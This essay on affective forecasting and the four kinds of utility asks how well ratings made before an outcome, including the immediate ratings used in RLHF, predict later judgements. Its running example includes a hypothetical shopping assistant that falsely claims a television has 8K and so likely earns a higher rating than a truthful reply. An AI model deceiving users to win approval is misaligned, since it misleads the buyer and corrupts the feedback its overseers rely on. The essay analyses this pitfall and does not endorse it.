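# Stated and experienced preferences: do judgements made before an outcome predict judgements made after it?

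## Judgements before, during and after an outcome

A *prior judgement* is a person's evaluation of an outcome before experiencing it, and can be a forecast, a stated preference or a choice. A *later judgement* is the same person's evaluation of the same outcome afterwards. Psychologists have studied how well the two agree mostly through research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings about a future event, and economists have studied it through the concept of utility. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train language models (the systems behind chat assistants) on people's ratings of answers, and those people usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it.

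Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant which of three televisions to buy. Her one firm requirement is 8K resolution, which has four times as many pixels as the more common 4K. The assistant recommends a set and assures her that it has 8K. She likes the answer and presses the thumbs-up button. The next day she orders the set. She watches it most evenings for a month, and then the shop emails to ask what she thinks of it.

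Someone could collect a judgement at at least five points in this story. Before she reads anything, an interviewer could ask how much she expects to enjoy an 8K set. Her thumbs-up is a judgement, and her order is also a kind of judgement, since she spent money on this set rather than another. During the month, a researcher could message her at odd moments to ask how she is enjoying what is on the screen. The fifth judgement is her review at the end. All five concern roughly the same television, but they may not agree. She might order with enthusiasm, spend the month annoyed by the menus, and still write a kind review.

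### Four kinds of utility

Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these judgements comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which starts from a change in the meaning of "utility". Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used the word for pleasure and pain, whereas modern economists use it for the weight an outcome has in decisions. They infer this weight from people's choices and then use it to explain those choices.

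The modern sense is what the article calls *decision utility*. An economist infers it from what the woman picks at the checkout or what she would be willing to pay. *Predicted utility* is her belief about how good or bad the experience will be. The two often go together, but she might buy the set because her brother has one, without forming any view of how much she will enjoy it.

Bentham's sense of utility also divides into two kinds. *Instant utility* is how good or bad the experience feels at a given moment, and researchers measure it through on-the-spot reports or physiological signs. The buzzing phone is a real method, called experience sampling. *Remembered utility* is her overall evaluation when she looks back, which the shop requests by email. It need not equal the sum of the moments, and Kahneman and colleagues developed a separate theory of how the moments should add up.

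Their example for distinguishing these concepts, which they credit to the economist Paul Romer, is a patient with unusually profound amnesia who has two toasters in his kitchen. The right one works normally. The left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and snatches back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects nothing bad from either toaster and is indifferent between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. An economist with a complete record of which toaster he used each morning, but no record of the gasps, would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

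Ordinarily, a person who gets a shock remembers it, uses the memory to make the next forecast, and bases the next choice on that forecast. The patient in the kitchen has intact instant utility, and his choices are consistent with his beliefs, but his experiences do not inform his later choices. A healthy person has a milder version of this problem whenever she chooses something for the first time. The television buyer, for example, has never lived with the set she is considering, so she has no memory of it to use in her forecast.

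Economists had two standard reasons for leaving experienced utility out of their work: nobody can observe or measure a feeling, and choices already supply all the information needed, since rational people choose what they will enjoy. The toaster example challenges the second reason. Against the first, Kahneman and colleagues point out that loudness and felt temperature are as subjective as pleasure, yet psychologists measure both and find that reported intensity rises with the physical stimulus in much the same way from one person to the next. They limit their analysis to cases in which somebody has already judged, on separate grounds, that the quality of the experience is what matters. That seems true of a television, but much less so of a career or a child.

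People report instant utility during the outcome. Researchers can use these reports to check a forecast, much as they use later judgements, because the people giving them are no longer guessing.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists' better-known distinction between stated and revealed preferences is easy to confuse with the contrast between prior and later judgements. Stated preference data, as Fiebig and Yoo (2019) describe them in *Econometrics of stated preferences*, record what respondents say they would do in a hypothetical but realistic situation, while revealed preference data record the choices people made. The environmental economists Hanley and Czajkowski likewise distinguish choices in hypothetical settings under an experimenter's control from behaviour in actual markets. The usual worry about stated preferences is that respondents don't have to act on them. Someone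 can tell an interviewer that she would pay $2,000 for an 8K television without spending the money.

That is a worry about whether the choice was real. The contrast between prior and later judgements is about when the person made it. An order at the checkout is about as revealed as a preference can be, and the buyer still places it before she has spent one evening with the set. A researcher who moves from surveys to sales data gets rid of the cheap talk and is no nearer to the missing experience. The two distinctions cross:

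| | Before living with the television | After living with it |
|---|---|---|
| In words | A forecast of enjoyment; "I would pay extra for 8K" | A review after a month |
| In deeds | The order | Sending the set back, or keeping it |

The buyer's order may not reflect what is good for her. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They think it sometimes makes sense to treat the two as identical, but name five factors that make a disparity more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Several of these apply to the television order, since the specifications are hard to read, the product is new to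 the buyer, and the adviser may well work for the shop. After using the television, she no longer lacks experience of it, but her judgement is still only evidence about her interests, because she can be wrong in hindsight too.

Governments face the same problem when they need to value something that has no market price, such as health or a stable community. In a discussion paper for the Green Book, the UK government's guide to economic appraisal, Fujiwara and Campbell discuss stated preference, revealed preference and a third technique, measuring subjective well-being. The third comes closest to a judgement made after the outcome, because the people who report their well-being are already living in the circumstances being valued.

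### How RLHF turns choices into scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate or rank highly. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to "which television should I buy?", but most people can choose between two answers.

At the AI company OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the procedure what became its standard form. They hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test and started from GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but did not reliably do as a user asked. The contractors wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then came the feedback:

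1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one, or ranks them all.
3. The team trains a second model, the *reward model*, on these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer as input and gives a single number, the score, as output.
4. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

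The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. The last step used another 31,000 without human labels, with the reward model scoring the answers instead of people. The team's main measure of success was again the judgement of people reading the answers. By that measure the training worked well. The contractors preferred answers from a small version of the resulting model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

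Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now one part of this kind of training, alongside imitation of sample answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Some developers replace part of the human feedback with feedback from another AI model, and some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Preference training is still the main tool for qualities that are hard for a program to check, especially tone and style.

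To train a reward model, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A leads by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. The gap between scores can also be calculated from the choices. If people pick A three times in four, the gap that fits is about 1.1. In training, the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to it. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty, which brings the scores into line with the choices.

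The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward score therefore has no zero point separating good answers from bad ones. Lambert similarly observes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. If both answers recommend a television without 8K, one is still chosen. According to Kahneman and colleagues, instant utility does have a zero point, because people recognise a neutral state between pleasant and unpleasant much as they recognise water that feels neither hot nor cold.

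*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for estimating utility from choices. In the 1997 terminology, a reward score is therefore an estimate of decision utility. It is based on what people chose, so it reflects whatever they believed when they chose it.

It also assumes that there is a preference to estimate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often form a judgement on the spot, or answer only because the task demands it. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They expect ratings to be most trustworthy where one answer is clearly better than the other, which was not the case for most of these prompts. When a rating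 changes over time, it is impossible to tell from the two numbers alone whether the rating was unstable or the person learned something. A rater who gives an answer 4 out of 5 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, without having used it in between, has given an unstable rating, whereas a buyer whose rating of a television falls from 4 to 2 after it arrives may have learned something about it.

### What an immediate rating is about

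An *immediate rating* comes from someone who has read an answer but does not yet know its consequences. A *hindsight rating* comes from someone who knows them or has seen a simulation of them. Immediate ratings fit less neatly under prior judgements than hindsight ratings do under later ones.

An immediate rating combines a later judgement of the text with a prior judgement of its consequences. When the buyer presses thumbs-up, she has read the whole answer, so there is little reason to doubt her judgement of whether it was clear, courteous or too long. But she has not yet used the television, so her judgement of the advice is a forecast of what will happen if she follows it.

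How much of a rating is a forecast depends on what the rater asked for. If she asked for a short poem about a goldfish, reading it is nearly the whole outcome, so a rating at the end comes after the experience that matters. If she asked for advice on purchases, health or careers, most of what matters happens after the rating. Computer code falls somewhere in between, depending on whether she has run it.

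Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the forecasting part a formal definition. They call it the person's *foresight value*: the utility she expects, averaged over the states of the world that she thinks possible once the conversation is over. With z for her state of mind at that point, b(z) for her beliefs about the world, and EU(s, z) for the utility she would expect in state s,

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over states s drawn from b(z)

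The difficulty is that the assistant has just helped form the beliefs in b(z). An answer can raise the foresight value by steering her to a better television or by making a television seem better than it is. In the shopping example, a customer insists on 8K, but none of the three sets has it. An assistant that falsely says one does will probably get a higher immediate rating than one that tells the truth, because the truthful reply leaves the customer with nothing to buy.

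There is some direct evidence that raters look ahead in this way. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a person comparing two routes for an AI agent, one quicker but harder to complete without disaster. Someone who believes the agent will perform perfectly after training may favour the quicker route. If the agent learns from this preference but still makes mistakes, the result can be catastrophic. The paper's human study confirmed that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect which behaviour they prefer.

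If people judge an answer's wording separately from its advice, learning the consequences should change their judgement of the advice but not of the wording. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that can test this. It asks users to rate a conversation as soon as it ends, with separate ratings for qualities such as clarity, relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness. It asks again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants completed 71 follow-ups. Their ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. This roughly fits the prediction, but the evidence from eight people is only suggestive, and a booking confirmation does not prove that the person followed the assistant's advice.

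Most of the people who supplied the original training data could not have given a second rating after the outcome. A contractor who compares two answers about televisions isn't going to buy one, so he is predicting how a purchase will turn out for someone else and will never learn the result. A user who rates answers in an app could be asked again later, but she too usually submits her rating before the television arrives.

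The reward model does not receive the two parts separately either. Some interfaces let raters grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have still reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training. A rater may have picked answer A partly for its clear prose and partly because she expected to like the television it recommended. The record shows only that she preferred A to B, so training makes later answers more likely to have both clear prose and recommendations that raters expect to like.

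## How accurately people predict their own reactions

How useful a rater's forecast is depends on how well people can predict what they will like. Psychologists' answers range from "badly" to "quite well", and much of the disagreement comes from measuring accuracy in different ways.

### Three measures of accuracy

Most studies report the average error, or *absolute accuracy*. A researcher asks people how happy an event will make them, asks how happy they are once it has happened, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the forecasts average 8 and the later reports average 6, the group overestimated by 2 points.

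*Relative accuracy* is how well forecasts predict the order of reactions, rather than their size. Researchers can measure it across people with a correlation, which is high if those who expected to be happiest after the event were the happiest. They can also measure it within one person by checking whether her forecasts rank several options in the same order as her later reactions do.

These measures can give completely different results. In the invented example below, Ana and Ben each predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they will enjoy four outings. They then go on all four and give the same ratings as each other.

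| Outing | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast | What both reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Walk on the coast | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Museum | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Office dinner | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Ana's forecasts are all 4 points too high, but she orders all six pairs correctly. Ben's forecasts and later ratings both average 4.5, so his average error is zero. Even without letting overestimates and underestimates cancel out, he misses by only 2 points on average, half as much as Ana. But he gets every pair wrong, and if he had time for only one outing, he would pick the office dinner.

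So choosing among options depends on predicting their order correctly, but the average error matters when someone weighs an option against a fixed cost. Ana will choose the right outing but may still pay too much for the ticket, because she expects a 10 and will get a 6. She may also go out when she would have been happier at home, unless she overrates an evening at home just as much.

The correlation across people helps identify who will need help. The psychologist Samuel Gosling, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, gives the example of an HIV clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive test than they had expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to decide whom to prepare most carefully for bad news. But this correlation can be high even when nobody can rank their own options. Suppose a cheerful man forecasts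 8 for every outing and enjoys them all at about 8, while a gloomy man forecasts 4 and gets about 4. The forecasts accurately predict the difference between the two men but don't help either of them choose an outing.

### Feelings in general and feelings about an event

By 2012 the standard finding in this field was the *impact bias*, people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings. Gosling and Michael Tyler Mathieu suspected that this finding was incomplete, because researchers had concentrated on average error. They reanalysed the raw data from 11 articles, covering 16 studies and 1,074 participants. In each study, the same people forecast their feelings about an event and later reported how they felt about it. People did better on relative accuracy than on absolute accuracy. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) gives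 the mean correlation from this meta-analysis as 0.28, which means that forecasts accounted for only about 8% of the variation in later feelings.

Levine and colleagues raised a different objection to the standard finding, about how the questions are worded. In a typical study, a researcher asks people to imagine that their candidate has won an election and predict how happy they will feel "in general" a few days later. After the election, the researcher asks how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the election. Levine's team thought most people take the first question to be about the election and the second to be about their lives. If so, a gap between the answers is almost guaranteed.

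Researchers asked 394 students to predict their feelings about the 2008 presidential election three weeks beforehand. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. The two questions produced nearly identical predictions, averaging 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale among Obama's supporters and 3.01 and 3.06 among supporters of his opponent, John McCain. After the election, the wording made a large difference. Asked about their feelings in general, both camps gave more moderate answers than they had predicted, and the gap was very large for McCain's supporters. Asked about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters felt almost exactly as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

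The correlation between forecast and later report was 0.30 with the general question and 0.89 with the specific one. The second figure pools Obama's supporters, who were pleased as they had expected, with McCain's, who correctly expected not to be. This difference between the groups would produce a high correlation even if people couldn't predict how pleased they would be compared with others on their own side. In a later study of exam grades, the correlation with the specific question was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues attribute the drop to the vagueness of the outcome, since a grade "lower than expected" could be slightly disappointing or a fail.

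Their evidence that people misread the question is more direct. Of the students asked to predict how happy they would be in general after an election, 75% said they had taken the question to mean how happy they would be when they thought about the result. In the exam study, two added questions made the intended meaning clear. This reduced the gap between forecast and experience from 1.94 points to 0.63 among students whose grades disappointed them. Misreading therefore seems to explain much of the overestimate, but not all of it.

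The paper's meta-analysis grouped 84 studies, with 9,870 participants in total, by how and how soon researchers asked about the experience. The table gives the average overestimate in each group in standardised units, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Question about the experience | Original estimate | Critics' recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 | none reported |
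| In general, immediately | 0.16 | none reported |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies |

The critics were Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original work on the impact bias. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), they objected that Levine's team had left out many studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty scheme to classify the rest, merged conditions meant to produce opposite effects, and miscoded some studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), accusing the critics of recoding individual studies instead of stating a rule and applying it to all of them. They also adopted the critics' codings for questions asked immediately about the event, except those for two articles.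 The overestimate with these questions was still significantly smaller than with general questions asked after a delay.

Part of the dispute was over what counts as a delay. In a 1998 experiment by Gilbert and others, people read a newspaper article about a child's death and answered questions about how well it was written before reporting their feelings. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call this a delay, because the readers would obviously still have the child in mind. Levine's team tested this with a similar experiment. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad they would feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the whole article averaged 4.33 if they reported their feelings straight away, 3.41 if they first answered the questions about the writing, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video.

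This supports the decision to treat the filler questions as a delay. The accuracy also looks rather fragile, since a forecast that was roughly right when people finished the article was 2 points too high after two minutes of video. The immediate gap was also an overestimate, although it was not statistically significant.

The two sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings in general, but disagree about whether the overestimate for feelings towards the event itself is moderate or close to zero. The meta-analysis can't settle this because each of the two groups the critics recalculated contained only seven studies.

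In later, larger field studies, reported in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) asked separately about the intensity of people's emotion, how often they would feel it, and the event's effect on their mood. In the first study, 643 students predicted how they would feel two days after receiving an exam grade. On nine-point scales, they overestimated intensity by 0.36, the effect on mood by 0.55 and frequency by 1.16. The overestimate was 2.02 with the older question about feelings in general.

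The second study followed 706 people through the 2016 presidential election. All of them had thought beforehand that one result would be good and the other bad. Their average error for intensity was 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They predicted their moods less accurately. People who had wanted Donald Trump to win overestimated the share of the day they would spend in a happy mood, and the rest overestimated the share they would spend in an angry or frightened one. The overestimate was about 8 percentage points in the week of the election and about 18 points three weeks later.

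The average error was 0.04 points because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.78 points, so a typical participant was off by more than a point. Lench and colleagues measured only absolute accuracy, so their results do not show whether people who expected to be the most upset actually were.

### Recent studies of more ordinary events

Elections and exams are unusual events, and the direction of the error is less predictable for other events. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) lists recent studies of people's average error in predicting how intense their emotions would be. People overestimated their unpleasant feelings in most of the studies that measured them. For pleasant feelings, overestimates and underestimates were about equally common. Some of these underestimates are also examples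 of the impact bias. In one study, people whose candidate lost an election overestimated how much the loss would reduce their pleasant feelings.

Yang, Conner and Sheeran (2025), in *Foreseeing versus feeling*, followed 857 people and eight health behaviours over three months, and found that the behaviours generally made people feel better than they had predicted. People who made more accurate forecasts also did more of the behaviours. Accurate forecasts may have encouraged them, but people who rarely did a behaviour also had less experience of it to report, so the cause isn't clear.

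In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (Christophe and Hansenne, 2021), 295 participants each named an event due to happen in four weeks, such as a grandson's first birthday or having to give relatives bad medical news, and predicted how they would feel shortly afterwards. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), the forecasts averaged 6.99 and the later reports 7.49. Here too the forecasts correlated with the reports. But each participant predicted a different event, so some of that correlation arises because some events, such as birthdays, are more pleasant than others, such as giving bad medical news.

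### From a correlation to a correct choice

The woman buying a television wants to know which of three sets she will like best, so the useful figure for her is how often a forecast puts two options in the right order. If forecasts and later ratings jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r, there is an exact conversion:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, pick two options at random. Call the difference between their forecasts the forecast gap, and the difference between their later ratings the rating gap. Both gaps also follow a normal distribution, centred on zero, and their correlation is again r. The forecasts have the order right if both gaps are positive or both are negative.

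If we plot the two gaps as a point on a plane, we can stretch the plane so that the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The line where the forecast gap is zero and the line where the rating gap is zero then cross at the centre at an angle of arccos(r). The gaps have opposite signs in two wedges of that angle, which together cover a share arccos(r)/π of all directions. The order is right in the remaining directions, so the probability that it is right is 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the formula above.

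At a correlation of 0, forecasts put two options in the right order 50% of the time, the same as tossing a coin. The figure rises to 59% at a correlation of 0.28, 67% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.8. These are averages over easy and hard pairs. At a correlation of 0.5, the order is right about 79% of the time when the forecasts for two options are two standard deviations apart, but only about 54% of the time when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Someone who has already narrowed her choice to two similar sets is close to the second case, although a mistake there will usually matter less.

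For the buyer, r must be the correlation across one person's options. Most studies instead report the correlation across people, and the formula then applies to comparisons between people. Mathieu and Gosling's 0.28 would mean that if two people face the same event, their forecasts correctly show which of them will feel worse about it 59% of the time. That is relevant to the HIV clinic, and not very encouraging, but it doesn't show how well either person can rank televisions. The buyer might do better than 0.28 suggests, because people use rating scales differently, which lowers the correlation across people without changing any one person's ranking. She might also do worse, like the cheerful man who gives every outing an 8 and so doesn't rank them at all.

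*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in separating how well people predict their typical feelings from how well they predict changes from day to day. In the first study, 209 adults in Australia predicted each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, then rated their feelings up to nine times during that day on a scale from 0 to 100. They predicted their typical feelings much better than the daily changes. Participants whose forecasts were on average 10 points higher than other people's also felt about 8 points more of the emotion. But when a participant forecast 10 points more than their own usual level, they felt only about 2.5 points more than usual.

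The paper's main results give these relationships as slopes. A rough conversion using the spread of the ratings gives a within-person correlation of about 0.3, which would mean that people order about 60% of pairs of days correctly. In the second study, 69 people in the United States spent two weeks naming, each morning, the event they were least looking forward to that day and predicting how it would make them feel. The same conversion gives a correlation of about 0.5 for these events, or about two-thirds of pairs ordered correctly. Nobody in either study was choosing between the days or events, and participants in the second made their forecasts only hours ahead, so these figures are at best a guide to how well people order options before a purchase.

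The average errors were mostly small. Compared with the ratings people gave during the day, their forecasts for the next day were about 3 points too high for pleasant feelings and nearly 6 points too high for unpleasant ones. Forecasts for the week ahead overestimated unpleasant feelings by 16 points. In the study of unpleasant events, people expected to feel worse than they did by 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

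The size of the error also depended on which later judgement the researchers used. When they compared the next-day forecasts with what people remembered that evening, the overestimate of unpleasant feelings disappeared. In *Back to Bentham?*'s terms, predicted utility was closer to remembered utility than to instant utility. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections may agree because both draw on memory.

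The weekly results fit this pattern less well. People who predicted a more pleasant or more unpleasant week than others tended to report one in their ratings during the week, but their forecasts did not predict the summary ratings they gave at the end. The team suggests this may be because a programming error left only 157 people with a summary rating. The smaller sample seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it was still large enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the one with the ratings during the week.

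### Predicting a change in liking

A buyer may know which of two televisions she will prefer on the first evening but not how she will feel about it after a month. In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) asked participants to predict how much they would like something in the future, then gave it to them every day for about a week. Depending on the experiment, it was ice cream, plain low-fat yoghurt or a short piece of music. Some participants came to like it more and others less, but the changes they predicted were almost unrelated to the changes that occurred.

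This test is harder than the others because it looks only at changes in ratings. A woman who loves ice cream and hates yoghurt can safely predict that she will still prefer ice cream next Friday, so she would score well if her forecasts were compared directly with her later ratings. Measuring only the change excludes what she knows about her present tastes. It also makes the data noisier, because a change includes the random error in two ratings instead of one, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. The participants may therefore have known slightly more about their future tastes than the result suggests.

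Rozin, Hanko and Durlach ran a similar test in 2006 with foods and body products, and found that people again predicted poorly how their liking would change with repeated use. They tested students and the students' parents. The parents predicted no better than the students, despite having many more years' experience of their own tastes.

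## Why forecasts go wrong: attention, adaptation and present state

Forecasts evidently go wrong for reasons other than lack of practice. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) lists six possible causes of error. One is that people picture the wrong event. "Going blind" can mean losing sight slowly or through a sudden injury, and someone who predicts how blindness would feel has probably imagined only one of these.

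Forecasts also go wrong when people know exactly what will happen. They forget about the rest of their lives, overlook how they will come to terms with a bad outcome, and assume that they will want in future what they want now. The first two mistakes produce the impact bias, which researchers originally called the *durability bias* because they thought people mainly misjudged how long a feeling would last. Assuming that present wants will continue can produce an error in either direction.

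### Forgetting the rest of life

People predicting how they will feel after an event tend to concentrate on that event and neglect the others that will surround it, a tendency Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) call focalism in their paper *Focalism*. A football fan asked in September how he will feel two days after a big win in November will think about the win, and not about the lectures and laundry that will be taking up most of his attention by then.

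In one experiment, 27 students at the University of Virginia who followed football predicted how happy they would be in general after a game about two months away. Virginia won, and the next evening the students answered a question about their happiness that did not mention football. Those who had made their forecasts without special preparation had expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual on a nine-point scale, but they were 0.14 points less happy than usual.

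A larger study of other fans suggests that they think little about a game a few days later. On the Monday or Tuesday after several games, students at Virginia and Virginia Tech wrote down what they had been thinking about that day. Only 3 of the 283 answers mentioned the weekend's game. The fans were also about as happy after a defeat as after a victory.

Levine and colleagues' objection to questions about happiness "in general" applies here, since the students may have thought they were predicting how they would feel about the game. Gilbert and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that people who don't realise they won't be thinking about an event have made a real mistake about the future, not one created by the wording of the question. That seems right only if the students understood the question as the researchers meant it.

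Attention can also distort judgements about where to live. *Does living in California make people happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) surveyed 1,993 students in the Midwest and Southern California, who rated either their own satisfaction with life or that of a student like themselves in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their own lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied because of the climate and cultural opportunities there.

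Loewenstein and Schkade (1997) point out in *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* that Californians were much more satisfied with their climate than students elsewhere were with theirs, and that students elsewhere judged this correctly. But those students mistakenly assumed that a large difference in one part of life would make a large difference to life as a whole. Someone in Ohio who imagines living in California thinks of the sunshine, but a student who already lives there also has exams, rent and a room-mate to think about. Nobody in the study moved, and the predictions were about another student, so the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how much a particular person would overestimate the benefit of moving.

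### Explaining away bad outcomes

People are good at finding ways to feel better about bad outcomes. An applicant who doesn't get a job may decide that the interviewer was a fool, or that the work would have been dull. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits of mind the *psychological immune system*, and the failure to allow for them *immune neglect*. A forecaster imagines the rejection and how much it will hurt, but doesn't consider how she will have explained it away by the end of the week.

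If this is right, people should overestimate their reactions to bad events more than their reactions to good ones, because nobody needs to explain away a success. Forgetting the rest of life should make them overestimate both. The first three studies in *Immune Neglect* fit the prediction. Students who had never been through a break-up expected their happiness two months after one to be 3.89 on a seven-point scale, but those who had been through one in the past two months averaged 5.42. Students without a partner predicted much more accurately how happy a relationship would make them. They expected 5.79, and students in new relationships averaged 5.91.

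Different people made the forecasts and the reports in that study, and some of the 36 students with a recent break-up had presumably wanted it. In a study of university lecturers, only seven people had recently failed to get a permanent post. The third study is more convincing in that the same people made both the forecasts and the reports. It followed voters after the 1994 election for governor of Texas, in which George W. Bush defeated Ann Richards. Richards supporters predicted that their happiness a month after a defeat would be 4.07, but it was 5.33. On average, they also expected their rating of Bush as a governor to stay at 2.93 out of 7, but it rose to 3.60 before he took office. This looks like people making the best of a result they couldn't change, although the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters.

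To test the explanation more directly, Gilbert and colleagues varied how easily people could explain away bad news. They told 91 women that they could earn $25 by testing products if they did well in an interview. Each woman answered questions into a microphone, supposedly for business students in the next room. Half thought that one student would decide alone, using questions with little relevance to the job. The others thought that three students would decide, using questions with a clear purpose, and would reject a woman only if all three independently agreed. Every woman then received a rejection letter.

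The table gives the average change in happiness since the start of the session, on a ten-point scale, among the 39 women in the final analysis who had also made forecasts.

| | Unfair decision | Fair decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for just after the rejection | −2.10 | −2.11 |
| Report just after the rejection | −0.40 | −0.68 |
| Forecast for ten minutes later | −1.90 | −2.00 |
| Report ten minutes later | 0.00 | −1.26 |

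The women expected the two kinds of rejection to feel the same. Ten minutes after being rejected, those who could blame an unfair decision had returned to their original level of happiness, and the others had not. Women who had made no forecasts showed a similar difference, so forecasting probably didn't cause it.

But most of the error was present immediately after the rejection. Among women who received an unfair decision, forecasts were 1.70 points too low for that moment and 1.90 points too low for ten minutes later. Immune neglect accounts for only a small part of this error, unless people can explain away bad news in seconds. It better explains why the two groups diverged over time, but the evidence for this is not strong, because the combined test of whether this pattern differed between forecasts and reports was not statistically significant.

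The experiment with the newspaper article about a child's death had a similar design. In one version the parents and babysitter had been careless, so a reader could blame them, and in the other they had done everything right. People who read summaries expected their fear and worry to rise by about the same amount after either version, 2.21 or 2.42 points on a nine-point scale. Among people who read the full articles, fear and worry rose by 0.12 points when the carers had been careless and 1.34 when they had been careful. Blame may not fully explain this difference, because the child with careless carers also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, which may have changed how readers felt about his death.

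People often make excuses without noticing. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that they have a reason not to look too closely, because an excuse stops working once a person recognises it as one. They also suggest that exaggerated forecasts may be useful. A student who knew how quickly she would get over failing an exam might not revise for it.

### Choices that people can reverse

People who overlook their ability to make the best of an outcome may also make worse choices. Gilbert and Ebert argue in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002) that people mostly begin to use this ability once they are stuck with an outcome. A buyer who can't return a small sports car has every reason to enjoy how snug it is, while one who can still return it keeps asking himself whether it is too small.

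They tested this by teaching Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. Only some were allowed to swap them over the next few days. Two or three days later, preference for the chosen print had grown more among students whose choice was final. A similar but only marginally significant difference remained about a week afterwards, when nobody could swap any longer. Other students, who predicted how they would feel, did not expect the option to swap to matter. Only one of the students who later reported their feelings had asked to swap.

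These students knew in advance whether their choice would be final, so those without a second chance might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out in an experiment with art posters. Students ranked nine posters, then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The researcher waited until they had chosen to tell them whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, but students who could exchange theirs did not. Of 89 other students who read a description of this experiment, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange.

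The results come from 25 people's later ratings of photographs and 29 people's later rankings of posters, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. They also don't show that people are wrong to want a returns policy. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to return something is valuable when a buyer doesn't know what she is getting, and the woman whose television turns out not to have 8K should be glad she can. There were no such surprises with the photographs and posters. If the effect also occurs with televisions, a buyer's review after a month will depend partly on whether she could have returned hers.

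### Assuming that present wants will last

Someone who shops for groceries when hungry buys too much. She knows she will be less hungry later but doesn't allow for it enough. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin call this *projection bias*, the tendency to exaggerate how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones.

Their 2003 article expresses the idea in a simple formula. Let u(c, s) be how much a person enjoys consuming c in state s, where the state might be her hunger, her mood or the weather. Then

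forecast = (1 − a) · u(c, future state) + a · u(c, present state)

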